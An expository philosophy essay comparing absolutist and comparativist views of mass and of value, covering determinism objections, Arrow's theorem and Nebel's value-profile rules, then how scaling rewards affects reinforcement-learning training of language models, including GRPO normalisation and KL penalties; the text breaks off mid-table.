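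Baker's main concern is determinism, which requires that the laws and the state of the world at one time fix its state at every other time. The comparativist has to describe the two cases identically at the moment of launch, because the ratio of the planet's mass to the projectile's is the same in both, as are the distances and velocities. Yet the projectile escapes in one case and returns in the other. If both cases obey the comparativist's laws, those laws allow one initial state to have two futures, although the textbook theory predicts only one.

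Sider notes in *Baker* that the argument describes both cases in the absolutist's terms. It therefore assumes that removing the absolute masses from each case leaves a world that obeys the comparativist's version of Newton's laws. Sider suspects this assumption is correct.

He also shows that absolute masses don't guarantee determinism by themselves. Suppose Mundy's absolutist states all the laws in terms of ratios. We can then take the history in which the projectile escapes and double every mass without changing the projectile's path. All the ratios stay the same, so the laws also allow this second history with the doubled masses, in which the projectile escapes instead of falling back. To exclude it, the absolutist needs a law that specifies how strongly a particular mass attracts things at a particular distance. In the textbook theory, the value of *G* determines this.

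### What the comparativist can reply

One reply is to let *G* vary. If all masses double and *G* halves, the product *GM* is unchanged, and so is every path under gravity. Jalloh (2024), in *The Π-Theorem as a Guide to Quantity Symmetries*, amends the argument against absolutism to account for such constants, and argues that the absolutist can reject the amended argument only by holding that the constants of nature could not have been different. But letting *G* vary doesn't restore determinism if the comparativist's law is only that *G* has some value, because different values lead to different futures.

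Sider considers stating the laws relative to a choice of scales instead. If we choose scales so that both planets get the same number for their mass, the law for the doubled case has a larger value of *G*, and each law predicts the right outcome. Determinism then holds relative to any choice of scales. But we can't state these laws without making an arbitrary choice. A scale chosen in one possible world also has no significance in another, so it is hard to use these laws to say what would have happened in different circumstances.

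Another reply relies on the "at-at" theory of motion, on which moving is just being at different places at different times. On this theory, the projectile's acceleration at launch depends on its positions just before and after. If we include those positions in the initial state, the two cases differ from the start, because the projectile slows down by about 9.8 metres per second every second near the Earth and by twice as much near the doubled planet. Baker thinks this is the most natural theory for comparativists to accept. But Newton's laws are supposed to tell us the acceleration, and this reply requires us to know it beforehand. Martens (2016) argues in *Against Reducing Newtonian Mass to Kinematical Quantities* that Newtonian gravity would lose its explanatory and predictive power if mass were fully reduced to distances, velocities and accelerations.

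Comparativists could also look to the entire history of the world. According to regularity comparativism, the laws and the absolute masses both come from whichever theory best summarises everything that ever happens. The projectile's later path then helps determine how massive the planet was at launch. Martens (2017), in *Regularity Comparativism about Mass in Newtonian Gravity*, concludes that the view is untenable. His most serious objection is that if absolute masses are only part of a good summary, we could treat mass ratios the same way.

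Schwarz asks whether comparativists would also need relations between different kinds of quantity. A relation that connected masses with distances and times could distinguish the two planets, because it would reflect how strongly each attracts things at a given distance. This is like treating the exchange rate between two scales as a basic fact. Such a relation would answer Baker's objection, but doubling every mass would then change some of the basic relations, and Dasgupta's argument assumed that it would change none of them.

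Dasgupta himself accepts Baker's conclusion. In *How to Be a Relationalist* (2020), where he calls his view "relationalism", he explains the conclusion with imaginary hand-shaped particles. Left-handed particles change colour when they collide, and right-handed ones don't. A relationalist thinks there is no property of being left-handed, only facts about which particles match each other in shape. The relationalist's law is therefore that matching particles behave alike in collisions and non-matching ones behave differently. If a world contains only two matching particles that are about to collide, this law implies that both will change colour or neither will, but it doesn't determine which or assign a probability to either outcome. If there are other particles, what happens in one collision depends on the results of others, which may be thousands of miles away.

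Dasgupta regards this kind of indeterminism and non-locality as a virtue. He argues that principles about the structure of the world that don't rest on observation have a poor record in physics, so it is not a serious objection to a theory that it violates one. He accepts that indeterminism in another sense would be a fault, but denies that relationalism leads to it. To separate the two senses, he has to distinguish two kinds of metaphysical possibility, so his reply depends on whether that distinction is sound.

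### Whether everything could have been twice as massive

According to comparativism, there is no separate possible world in which all masses are doubled. It therefore seems to imply that the many people who would say everything could have been twice as massive are wrong. The moral analogue of this doubling is an amplified theory, which increases every difference in choice-worthiness by the same factor.

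Dasgupta's answer adapts an idea of the philosopher David Lewis. If history repeats itself forever and you live in the first cycle, you might think you could have lived in the second. Lewis could agree without adding another possible world, because the person who plays your part in the second cycle can serve as your counterpart and so represent how things might have been for you.

Sider calls the corresponding account of mass "cheap doubling". We group all objects by mass and match each group with the one whose objects are twice as massive, so the 1 kg objects go with the 2 kg objects, the 2 kg objects with the 4 kg objects, and so on. This matching preserves every mass ratio between the groups. "Everything could have been twice as massive" is true because each group has a counterpart in the actual world whose objects are twice as massive.

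This works perfectly only if every group has a double, and in a world with finitely many objects, the heaviest group has none. Sider also asks whether the objection would return if we understood possibility without counterparts, as any logically consistent arrangement of fundamental properties and relations. Comparativists would then have to deny that the doubling is possible, because on their view there are no absolute masses to rearrange.

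Cheap doubling also doesn't explain why the projectile would have fallen back. It redescribes the actual history, in which the projectile escapes. To say that the projectile would have returned if everything had been twice as massive, a comparativist needs a second history.

### The squared mass-ratios puzzle

Dasgupta treats two descriptions as equivalent if a change of unit would remove the difference between them. Tricard (2025), in *The squared mass-ratios puzzle for Comparativism*, uses this principle against comparativists. Suppose three objects have masses of 1, 2 and 3 kg. The second is twice as massive as the first, and the third is 1.5 times as massive as the second and three times as massive as the first. If we square these ratios, we get 4, 2.25 and 9. The order is the same, and the ratios still fit together, since 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 4 × 2.25 = 9.

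According to Tricard, the comparativist's basic relations have only an order and a way of combining two of them to get a third. Squaring the numbers we assign to them preserves this structure, so nothing in the structure explains why we should label a certain relation "twice" rather than "four times". If a second world had the same mass ratios as the first but squared, we could take the square root of every label and describe both worlds with the same numbers. By the comparativist's own principle, the two worlds would therefore not be fundamentally different.

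But the two worlds are obviously different. In the first, the two lighter objects together balance the heaviest one, because 1 + 2 = 3. In the second, the masses are in the proportion 1 to 4 to 9, so the two lighter objects together are too light to balance the heaviest. Under the comparativist's own laws of motion, the two worlds also have different futures. Martens had noticed the problem earlier, in a note crediting Zee Perry.

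Comparativists might insist that the squared world is different because its objects stand in different basic relations, even though the structure of those relations is the same. But absolutists can say the same about a world with doubled masses. Tricard thinks any good reason for comparativists to stop at mass relations would also be a good reason for absolutists to stop at masses.

They might also say that measurement settles which ratio is which. If five copies of *y* balance *x*, the relation itself seems to involve the number 5. Tricard replies that this assumes that the masses of the copies add up, which the basic relations don't guarantee. He finds the same assumption in a method based on collisions. If two bodies meet head-on, stick together and stop, we can infer that their masses are inversely proportional to their speeds, so a body moving at 1 m/s that stops one moving at 3 m/s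 is three times as massive. But this relies on defining momentum as mass times velocity. We could use the square of that product instead and get the same ordering of momenta. To rule this out, we have to assume that masses or momenta add.

Tricard accepts that comparativists can consistently respond by positing further relations between the mass relations, which fix how many times one mass relation must be repeated to match another. But this requires more unobservable structure, so comparativism loses the advantage of simplicity that made it attractive. Tricard concludes that comparativists are no better off than absolutists in this respect, not that comparativism is false.

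One version of comparativism in Sider's account seems to avoid the puzzle without that addition. Instead of ratios, it starts with two basic relations: "at least as massive as", and a relation that holds between three objects when the first two together are as massive as the third. Doubling every mass preserves both relations. Squaring the ratios breaks the second, since masses of 1, 2 and 3 satisfy it but masses of 1, 4 and 9 don't. But this version depends heavily on which objects exist. In a world with only two particles, one three times as massive as the other, no two objects together are as massive as a third, so the basic relations determine which particle is more massive but not by how much.

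## Whether goodness comes in absolute amounts

The dispute about mass has a counterpart in ethics. Absolutists about value think that one life is better than another because each has a certain amount of goodness. Comparativists deny this, so they think it makes no sense to say that every life could have been twice as good while all the relations between lives stayed the same.

### Values as magnitudes

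Some absolutists about mass treat a magnitude such as 2 kg as an abstract thing that would exist even if no object had that mass. Nebel cites the philosopher Krister Bykvist as defending the same view about value, on which a painting's value is distinct from the painting and from any number we use to represent it. Some values are greater than others, and two values can combine to make a third. Unlike masses, particular values don't have names, but we could choose one pleasant experience and call its value one unit.

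Realists about value magnitudes say that one thing is better than another if its value is greater. This definition makes sense of comparisons that don't involve two different things. Someone who says she used to be a better friend means that her value then was greater than her value now, not that she is now worse than herself. If she says she could have been a better friend, she is comparing her actual value with one she might have had. If her parents overrate her, the value they think she has is greater than her actual value. Bertrand Russell told a joke about a yacht owner who misunderstood a similar comparison of size. When a guest said he had thought the yacht was larger than it was, the owner replied that it was not larger than it was. The guest meant that the size he had expected was greater than the yacht's actual size.

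Comparisons between moral theories have the same form. According to the philosopher Peter Singer, animals have more value than common-sense morality implies. A realist can take this to mean that animals have a greater amount of value on Singer's theory than on the common-sense one. Realism explains what such a claim means, but not how to find out whether it is true.

Realism also makes values easier to measure. We can measure mass by putting copies of a stone in a pan, but nobody can join two people into one person who is twice as virtuous. Copying a rare stamp doesn't work either, because each copy makes the stamp less rare and so less valuable. If values themselves combine, we don't need to copy or join the things that have them. One person is twice as good as another if the first person's value equals the second person's value combined with itself.

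The philosopher G. E. Moore thought that the value of a whole could differ from the sum of the values of its parts. For example, looking at a painting might be as good as listening to a piece of music, but it might be better to follow the painting with the music than with a second, nearly identical painting. If we added up only the values of the experiences, the two pairs would be equally good. A realist can still add up the values by giving variety a value of its own. If each experience is worth 10 and the variety is worth 3, the mixed pair is worth 23 and the other pair 20.

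Realists have to accept abstract values that perhaps nothing has, with a separate collection for each kind of value, such as moral and aesthetic value. They also have to treat "greater than" and "combines with" as basic relations between these values. Nebel is inclined to accept abstract values, but finds he has no intuitive grasp of what it is to combine them.

A comparativist can explain many of the same comparisons without making values fundamental. Nebel mentions the option of treating a value as a class of equally good pairs, each consisting of a person and a possible world. "I could have been better off" then means that the pair of me and some other world is better than the pair of me and this one. We could also add times to the pairs. This approach still needs abstract things, since it refers to possible worlds. But it suggests that we need a way to compare things across worlds and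 times, and it leaves open whether the values explain the comparisons or the comparisons explain the values.

### Betterness without value

A more radical view is that one thing can be better than another even if neither has any value. In *Detaching Betterness From Value*, Rønnow-Rasmussen (2023) asks whether this is possible. He first considers the claim that *x* is better than *y* only if *x* has more goodness or less badness than *y*, and notes that it needs an amendment because something with no value is better than something bad.

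One of Rønnow-Rasmussen's examples is an empty canvas. Someone might think a yellow spot would make it better without thinking that the spotted canvas was good or that the empty one was bad. In another, your partner moves an armchair whose position you had no opinion about, and you say the new place is better because you can now reach the lamp without getting up. He asks whether you must now also think that reaching the lamp without getting up is good.

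One objection is that you value the change itself, so you are comparing a good event with a valueless state of affairs. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that this may be true in some cases, but that someone who prefers the spotted canvas seems to be comparing two canvases. He gives more weight to the objection that the canvas or the armchair is good as a means to something else. For example, the yellow spot may be the start of a good painting. He thinks his opponents should concede that one thing can be better than another when neither is good for its own sake, but argue that one of them must at least be useful or contribute to something good.

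Some philosophers hold that *x* is better than *y* when there is reason to prefer *x* to *y*. If so, the examples are less surprising, because we can prefer the spotted canvas without believing it is good. Rønnow-Rasmussen aims to show that the usual objections are weaker than they look, but he doesn't claim to have settled the question.

Realists about value magnitudes have to reject the examples as he describes them. They can define the neutral value as the one that makes no difference when we combine it with another. Anything better than a neutral thing is then good, so if the empty canvas is neutral, the spotted canvas must be good, however slightly. A realist could say this sounds wrong only because we usually save "good" for clearer cases.

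Rønnow-Rasmussen's examples concern only which of two things is better. If he is right about them, they count against the claim that betterness always comes from amounts of goodness, but they don't show that the gap in value between two lives has no size, or that nothing has an amount of value.

### Sen's utility profiles

Economists face a version of this question when they ask how to rank options that are better for some people and worse for others. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that start with a ranking of the options for each person, according to how good they are for that person, and produce an overall ranking. He wanted such a rule to meet four conditions:

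- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If one option is better than another for everyone, it is better overall.
- The overall ranking of two options depends only on how those two options rank for each person.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person for whom whatever is better is always better overall.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four if there are at least three options.

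In 1970 Amartya Sen proposed that the problem was a lack of information. In his framework, each person has a utility function, which gives each option a number for how good it is for that person. A utility profile is a list of everyone's utility functions. Rules that start with utility profiles, such as adding up everyone's utilities, can meet versions of all four conditions.

But the numbers may contain more information than the facts they represent. If well-being can only be ranked, for example, sums of utilities are meaningless. Sen therefore required any two profiles that represent the same facts to lead to the same overall ranking. This requirement takes a different form for each view of what we can compare, and economists call these forms invariance conditions.

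| What we can compare | Changes that must not affect the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Levels within each person's scale | Any change that keeps each person's order |
| Gaps within each person's scale | A separate positive affine transformation for each person |
| Gaps within and between people's scales | Positive affine transformations with the same multiplier for everyone |
| Ratios of levels, including between people | Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number |

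Sen noticed a problem with these conditions in 1977. As with a list of masses, doubling every number in a profile could mean that everyone is twice as well off or only that we have halved the unit. The conditions treat the two cases alike because the profile contains only numbers. Sen explained this by saying that personal welfare has no natural unit.

In *Utils and Shmutils*, Nebel (2021) shows why the difference matters. According to critical-level utilitarianism, adding a person to the population makes things better only if that person's well-being is above a certain level. Suppose the level is 5 units. If one person has 10 units, adding a second person with 1 unit makes things worse. If both were ten times as well off, the second person would have 10 units, and adding them would make things better. The view therefore violates the condition in the last row of the table.

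Now suppose we only switch to a unit one tenth the size. The second person's 1 becomes 10 and the critical level becomes 50, so adding that person is still bad. The view doesn't depend on our choice of unit. The invariance condition was supposed to exclude rules that depend on arbitrary units, but it also excludes this one.

### Why gaps within each scale are not enough

Sen showed that knowing how large the gaps are for each person, without comparing one person with another, doesn't help us escape Arrow's theorem if we accept the invariance condition in the second row of the table. Any rule that meets this condition also meets the one in the first row, so it can use only each person's ranking.

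The proof considers two options at a time. Suppose Ann's utilities for them are 0 and 1, and some order-preserving change turns these into 5 and 50. Multiplying by 45 and adding 5 has the same effect on both numbers. In general, if an order-preserving change turns *u* and *v* into *p* and *q*, we can get the same result by multiplying by

*a* = (*q* − *p*)/(*v* − *u*)

and adding *p* − *au*. The multiplier is positive because the order stays the same. If *u* and *v* are equal, it is enough to add a constant. We can do this separately for each person.

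The overall ranking of the two options depends only on people's utilities for those two, so it can't depend on which kind of change we made. A rule that ignores every affine transformation must therefore ignore every order-preserving change too. This is because a gap on an interval scale has a size only in comparison with another gap, and two options give each person only one gap. A third option would provide another, but Arrow's third condition prevents us from using it.

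A two-person case shows how a dictator emerges. Assume that only well-being matters, and write Ann's utility first and Bob's second. If (1, 0) is better than (0, 1), Ann wins every conflict, because order-preserving changes turn this pair into any other in which Ann gains and Bob loses. If (0, 1) is better, Bob wins every conflict for the same reason. If they are equally good, then (2, 0) and (1, −1) are also as good as (0, 1), because Ann still does better and Bob worse than in (0, 1). That would make (2, 0) and (1, −1) equally good, but (2, 0) is better for both people. So (1, 0) and (0, 1) can't be equally good, and either Ann or Bob is a dictator.

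Economists usually conclude that we can escape Arrow's theorem only if we can compare the well-being of different people.

### Values in place of numbers

Nebel rejects this conclusion in *Ethics without numbers*. He replaces each person's utilities with the values the utilities are supposed to represent. A value profile lists how good each option is for each person, and a rule turns each value profile into an overall ranking. Nebel allows for several views of what values are, but sets aside the view that there are no values, only things that are better or worse than each other.

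He then states directly which relations hold between the values. The values might only be ordered, or we might also be able to compare the gaps between them, and each relation might hold across different people's values or only within one person's. If we can't compare different people's values, we leave out relations between them. The profile contains no numbers, so we don't need an invariance condition to stop us from relying on arbitrary ones.

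Transforming a value profile therefore really changes how well off people are. The condition for ratio scales becomes the moral claim that if each option in one pair is twice as good for everyone as its counterpart in another pair, both pairs must rank in the same order. Someone could accept this claim, but it doesn't follow from the fact that well-being lacks a natural unit.

Nebel makes the same point with trees. Suppose trees start at a height of 1 metre and double in height every year. Ann grows one tree for one year and another for two, so their average height is 3 metres. Bob grows two trees for 21 months each, and they average about 3.4 metres. If all these periods were twelve times as long, Ann's trees would be taller on average. Expressing the original periods in months instead of years also multiplies the numbers by twelve, but it doesn't change the trees. Time has no natural unit,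 but nobody would conclude that exponential growth is therefore impossible.

Nebel describes a rule that avoids dictatorship even if people's values have only an order. We choose a level for each person and prefer the option that puts more people above their own level. If there is a tie, we choose the option that is better for Ann, and if the options are equally good for her, the one that is better for Bob. Ann isn't a dictator, because she loses when her preferred option puts fewer people above their levels.

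Nebel argues by analogy that the rule can check whether Ann and Bob are each above a special level without comparing them with each other. We can say that one object is cooler than boiling water and that another is heavier than the standard kilogram, but this doesn't imply that the first is cooler than the second is heavy.

### Interval-weighted summation

The rule with levels ignores how much people gain or lose, except in deciding whether they cross a line. If we can compare gaps within each person's scale, Nebel has a rule that uses them, which he calls interval-weighted summation. It picks one gap in value for each person as a benchmark. Option *v* is at least as good as option *w* exactly when

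Σ (gap from *wᵢ* to *vᵢ*)/(benchmark for *i*) ≥ 0,

where *vᵢ* and *wᵢ* are the values of the two options for person *i*, and losses count as negative.

Suppose that if *v* is chosen instead of *w*, Ann gains three times her benchmark and Bob loses twice his. The sum is 3 − 2 = 1, so *v* is better. If Bob lost four times his benchmark, the sum would be −1 and *w* would be better, so neither person is a dictator. Each ratio compares two gaps on the same person's scale, so the calculation doesn't require knowing whether Ann's benchmark is larger than Bob's.

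The rule breaks the invariance condition that led back to Arrow's theorem. If every gap in Bob's well-being doubled while his benchmark stayed the same, his loss in the first example would rise from two benchmarks to four, and *w* would become better. Measuring Bob's well-being in a smaller unit wouldn't have this effect, because his loss would still be twice his benchmark.

The rule sets an exchange rate between people, since one benchmark for Ann counts as much as one benchmark for Bob. The rate tells us how to weigh a gain for one person against a loss for the other, and it could be correct even if there were no fact about whether the gain or the loss was larger. A critic might say that setting this rate already compares people, but physical constants also relate quantities of different kinds without making them comparable in size.

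The choice of these benchmarks is harder to explain. The rule's ranking stays the same if all of them grow by the same factor, but it can change if only Bob's grows. Nebel says that the special levels in a similar rule could be a brute fact about which distributions of well-being are better. Someone who could compare well-being between people could explain the benchmarks by saying that they are equally large. Without such comparisons, we may be unable to explain why Bob's benchmark isn't half the size, which would double the weight of his losses.

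We could instead base each person's benchmark on the available options, for example by using the gap between that person's best and worst options. If Bob's gaps doubled, his benchmark would double too, and the ranking would stay the same. But the ranking of two options could change when a third became available, which violates Arrow's third condition.

### Automorphism Invariance

Nebel thinks that if the invariance conditions are true, a more general principle should explain why. An automorphism is a one-to-one mapping of a structure onto itself that preserves all its relations. If values have an order and a way of combining, doubling every value is an automorphism. If each person's values have only their own separate interval scale, stretching the differences between Bob's values without changing Ann's is also an automorphism.

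The principle he calls Automorphism Invariance requires that if an automorphism turns one value profile into another, both lead to the same overall ranking. It implies every condition in the table, so it excludes interval-weighted summation, the rule with special levels, and critical-level utilitarianism.

One argument for it is that we can tell how well off someone is only by comparing them with other people or other options. If two profiles matched in all these comparisons, we could never find out which was correct. If they also led to different rankings of the options, we couldn't know which ranking to use.

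Nebel replies that we have no guarantee that we can know the correct ranking. We would still know part of it, since an option that is better for everyone is better on both profiles. And we don't always have to work out how well off people are before judging which option is better. We may be more confident in some of these judgements than in any rule or profile, and use them as evidence for both the rule and the profile.

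This reply relies on a difference between ethics and physics. Dasgupta used what physicists know about the laws to argue that nobody could detect a doubling of every mass. In ethics, the rule for ranking options plays the role of the laws, and that rule is what is in dispute. If we assume that the rule satisfies Automorphism Invariance, judgements about which option is better can't distinguish the two profiles. Without that assumption, we might be able to tell them apart because they should be ranked differently. An argument that starts from the claim that the profiles are indistinguishable therefore risks assuming what it is meant to prove.

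A comparativist can accept this and still doubt that we can learn absolute amounts from moral judgements. Suppose we are sure that *v* is better than *w*, and explain this by saying that Ann gains three benchmarks and Bob loses two. We would reach the same verdict if Bob's loss and his benchmark were both twice as large. However many options we judge, we can learn only how large the gaps are relative to the benchmarks. Similarly, doubling every mass and halving the gravitational constant leaves every path under gravity unchanged.

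The comparativist could go further and treat it as a basic fact that a certain gap for Ann matters as much as a certain gap for Bob. Doubling only Bob's gaps would change this relation, so it would no longer be an automorphism. Doubling everyone's gaps would still be an automorphism, but it only doubles the total in interval-weighted summation and never reverses a ranking. The comparativist could then keep both interval-weighted summation and Automorphism Invariance. An opponent could object that this assumes how much each gap matters, which the rule was supposed to determine.

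### Whether rescaled profiles are different possibilities

Comparativists may also say that two profiles related by an automorphism don't differ. If so, the profiles must lead to the same ranking, because they describe the same facts. This would answer Sen's worry about confusing a change in well-being with a change of unit, since doubling everyone's well-being wouldn't be a real change.

Nebel doubts that the profiles must be the same just because we can't tell them apart. We may be unable to rule out that an evil demon is producing all our experiences, but we don't conclude that a world with a demon is the same as the ordinary world. He thinks we have, at most, some reason to prefer theories without undetectable facts about welfare.

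The comparativist can reply that Dasgupta's argument about mass combined undetectability with a further premise, that we can do without absolute masses. We can't do without the difference between a real table and an illusion of one, since the two worlds contain different things. But if the relations between values are enough for ethics, absolute amounts add nothing. Whether they are enough depends on whether a rule such as critical-level utilitarianism is correct, which is part of the dispute about the moral laws.

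Nebel also argues that Automorphism Invariance wouldn't follow even if the two profiles couldn't both describe real possibilities. Economists consider many profiles mainly because we don't know which one is correct, and we can be unsure between two hypotheses even if one is impossible. For example, before chemists discovered what water is, people couldn't rule out that it was something other than H₂O, though many philosophers think it could not have been anything else. Similarly, we might be unsure which of two value profiles is correct, and a rule could give a different ranking for each.

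This reply works best for someone who is unsure whether comparativism is true. The hypotheses about water describe different chemical structures, so there was something to discover. A convinced comparativist thinks that once we know all the relations, there is nothing left to discover about whether everyone is twice as well off as we suppose. On this view, if the two profiles were ranked differently, the difference would have no basis in anyone's well-being.

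### Simplicity

Nebel accepts that theories are simpler if they satisfy Automorphism Invariance, because they don't need special levels or benchmarks. He also agrees that some violations are unattractive. One example is a rule that picks one utility function for each person and adds up the results when people's values have only an order. Nebel compares this to ranking objects by adding their mass in grams to their height in inches. The rule treats an arbitrary way of labelling a ranking as a moral fact, and it needs as many special levels as there are values.

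But Nebel thinks simplicity is only one consideration, and that we should accept a special level if we have strong enough reasons for a theory that needs one. Physicists accept a gravitational constant because the law of gravity requires it. Nebel admits that no moral rule is as certain as a physical law, but still thinks it would be unreasonable to reject an attractive rule only because it contains a constant.

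His main example is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it, regardless of how well off others are. He shows that prioritarians can't accept the invariance condition for ratio scales if some lives are worse than neutral and the ranking has no sudden jumps. Suppose four people each have a well-being of 0. For some amount *w*, raising the first person to 1 and lowering the second to −*w* is exactly as good as leaving everyone at 0. The invariance condition lets us double every number, so (2, −2*w*, 0, 0) is also as good as (0, 0, 0, 0).

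Prioritarians think we can improve the doubled distribution by moving one unit from the first person to the third and *w* units from the fourth to the second. The result, (1, −*w*, 1, −*w*), must therefore be better than (0, 0, 0, 0). But we can also reach it by making the original exchange twice, once for each pair of people. Each exchange leaves things equally good, so both together should as well, and the result would have to be both better than (0, 0, 0, 0) and equally good.

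Prioritarians can avoid the contradiction by giving up the invariance condition. One version of their view, named after the economists Kolm and Pollak, gives each person with well-being *v* a score of

−e^(−*v*/λ)

and adds up the scores, where λ is a fixed amount of well-being. If everyone has λ, the average score is about −0.368. If half of them have λ/2 and the other half have 2λ, it is about −0.371, so the equal distribution is better. If everyone's well-being is halved in both cases, the averages become about −0.607 and −0.573, and the unequal distribution is better.

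A comparativist could reject prioritarianism, but that would be a lot to give up for a view about the metaphysics of value. They could instead define λ, or a critical level, as the goodness of a particular life. Doubling the value of every life would then double the level as well, and the rankings would stay the same.

This requires a life that can serve as a standard, as the metal cylinder near Paris once did for mass. Such a life is hard to find if how good a life is for someone depends on what that person cares about. A quiet life in a monastery might be wonderful for Ann and miserable for Bob. The comparativist would therefore also have to say whose life sets the standard, and why a change in that person's values should affect how much everyone else's well-being counts.

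## What the size of a reward does in training

An engineer can double every reward in a training run and see what changes, which nobody can do with the goodness of lives. The goal of training is the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The learning process is the search for that policy. Changing the size of the rewards can make this search fail even if the goal stays the same.

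### Changes that leave the best policy alone

If we multiply every reward by 3, every policy's expected total reward triples, so the best policy stays the best. The same is true for any positive constant.

Adding a constant to the reward for each step can change which policy is best. If we add *c* per step, an episode of *T* steps earns *cT* more. This makes no difference if all episodes have the same length, because every policy gains equally. But suppose a robot in a maze gets −1 for each step until it leaves, and can take a route of 5 steps or one of 20. The totals are −5 and −20, so the short route is better. If we add 2 to every step, the totals become 5 and 20, so the long route is better, and staying in the maze is better still. The order changes because the robot earns nothing after it leaves, so it receives the added constant only for the steps it spends in the maze.

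Language models usually get one reward for a whole answer, so adding a constant to that reward is harmless. But adding a small bonus for each word would favour long answers.

In some cases only the order of the rewards matters. If a system can give any answer to any question, its best policy is to give the top-ranked answer each time, however far ahead that answer is. The sizes matter when outcomes depend on chance, or when improving one answer makes another worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two models on three prompts. The first model fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. The second does slightly better on the other two, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, but the first does far more good. They also found such trade-offs in a real training run, where the model came to fit people's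 preferences better on average but worse on 27% of the 100 examples they tracked.

### Step sizes and clipping

A typical algorithm trains a system in small steps. After the system gives an answer, the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of that answer in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better or worse the reward was than expected. The engineer sets a learning rate, which multiplies every step. In the simplest version, doubling all the rewards has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. If the steps are too large, training can become unstable, and if they are too small, the system may not improve much before the computing budget runs out.

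With a single reward, GRPO subtracts the average reward of each group of answers and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) notes that multiplying the reward by a positive constant therefore does not change the result. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets the division as a step size that adapts to each prompt. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If the system is right half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles the gap between right and wrong. If the system is right 1% of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and the gap grows tenfold.

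But this treats tiny differences like large ones. Two answers with rewards of 0.500 and 0.501 get the same advantages as two answers with rewards of 0 and 1. If the first difference is only an error in the reward model, the system learns from it as strongly as it would from a real difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in each update, and this bound quadruples when the standard deviation of the rewards halves.

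In 2013, long before GRPO, researchers at DeepMind trained agents to play Atari games, whose scores differ greatly in size. To use the same learning rate for every game, they counted each positive reward as 1 and each negative reward as −1. This clipping can change which policy is best, unlike a change of unit. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a pellet is worth 10 points and the first ghost is worth 200. A player with time for either five pellets or one ghost should go for the ghost, but after clipping the pellets earn 5 and the ghost earns 1. In 2016 Hado van Hasselt and colleagues proposed continually rescaling the values the agent learns to predict, so that one algorithm could handle scores of very different sizes.

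An experiment by Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, shows how much the search can suffer when the goal stays the same. They trained agents on Acrobot, a simulated two-part arm that has to swing up to a certain height. The usual reward is −1 for each step and 0 for the step that reaches the target. In one condition, they subtracted the lowest reward from every reward and divided by 100, which turns these numbers into 0 and 0.01. Each later step counted for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so an agent that reaches the target on step *T* earns

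−10(1 − 0.9^(*T*−1)) with the usual reward, and 0.01 × 0.9^(*T*−1) with the changed one.

The second total is a positive affine transformation of the first, so both rank all policies the same way. Yet after 1,000 episodes, neural-network agents won nearly every episode with the usual reward and only about 60% with the changed one. One likely reason is that the usual reward makes every failed action look worse than an untried one, which encourages exploration. The changed reward gives the agent no information until it first succeeds, and the reward for that success is only 0.01.

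### The penalty for leaving the reference model

When engineers train a language model on rewards, they often penalise it for drifting from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. If π(*y*) is the probability that the trained model gives answer *y*, and π_ref(*y*) is the probability that the reference model gives it, the goal is to maximise the average of

*r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*))

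over the answers the trained model gives. The average of the logarithm is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the price of drift. The best policy is

π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β)/*Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, we can solve this equation for *r*(*y*) and substitute the result into the goal, which becomes

β log *Z* − β × (the divergence of π from π\*).

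The first term does not depend on the policy we choose. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best choice.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80% of the time, and A earns a reward of 1 while B earns 0. If β is 1, the best policy gives A about 40% of the time. Doubling the reward raises this to about 65%. Halving β has the same effect, because 2*r*/β equals *r*/(β/2). Adding a constant to both rewards doesn't change the policy, because *Z* cancels it.

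With this penalty, the size of the reward affects the goal as well as the search. But the goal depends only on the ratio of *r* to β, just as the paths of bodies under gravity depend only on the product *GM*. A reward difference of one point multiplies the odds of the better answer by e^(1/β), so its effect depends on β.

Whitfill and Slocum nevertheless state that we can multiply rewards by any constant without loss. This is consistent with the formula because they treat the limit on drift as a fixed set of permitted models. Doubling the reward doesn't change which permitted model is best, though it doubles the β needed to keep the model within the same limit. If the designer fixes β instead, doubling the reward makes the model drift further. So the unit of reward is arbitrary only if the designer fixes the limit on drift rather than β.

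Doubling the reward has no such effect in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards before applying the penalty. But this division makes the penalty's relative strength vary between prompts. When the answers to a prompt earn nearly the same reward, dividing magnifies the differences between their rewards, so the same β does less to keep the model close to the reference model.

### Weights and units

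Designers who use several rewards usually multiply each one by a weight and add the results. If we measure one reward in a unit a hundred times smaller, its numbers become a hundred times larger, and we have to divide its weight by 100 to keep the sum the same. We therefore can't tell how important a reward is from its weight alone. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores diagrams of business processes on three kinds of quality and gives one kind three times the weight of each of the others. The paper does not claim that these weights are "optimal in any absolute sense". The kind with the largest weight has the most influence only if its scores differ enough between diagrams. If two diagrams differ by 0.1 on that kind and by 0.5 on another, weights of 3 and 1 make the differences 0.3 and 0.5, so the second kind has more influence.

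Standardising the rewards removes their units, but the result depends on whether we standardise them before or after adding them together. Suppose a system gives four answers to a question. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and another 0.1 if it is short.

| Answer | Correctness | Brevity | Sum | Sum, then standardised | Each standardised, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct and short | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 | 2 |
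| 2. Correct and long | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3. Wrong and short | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 4. Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.09 | −2 |

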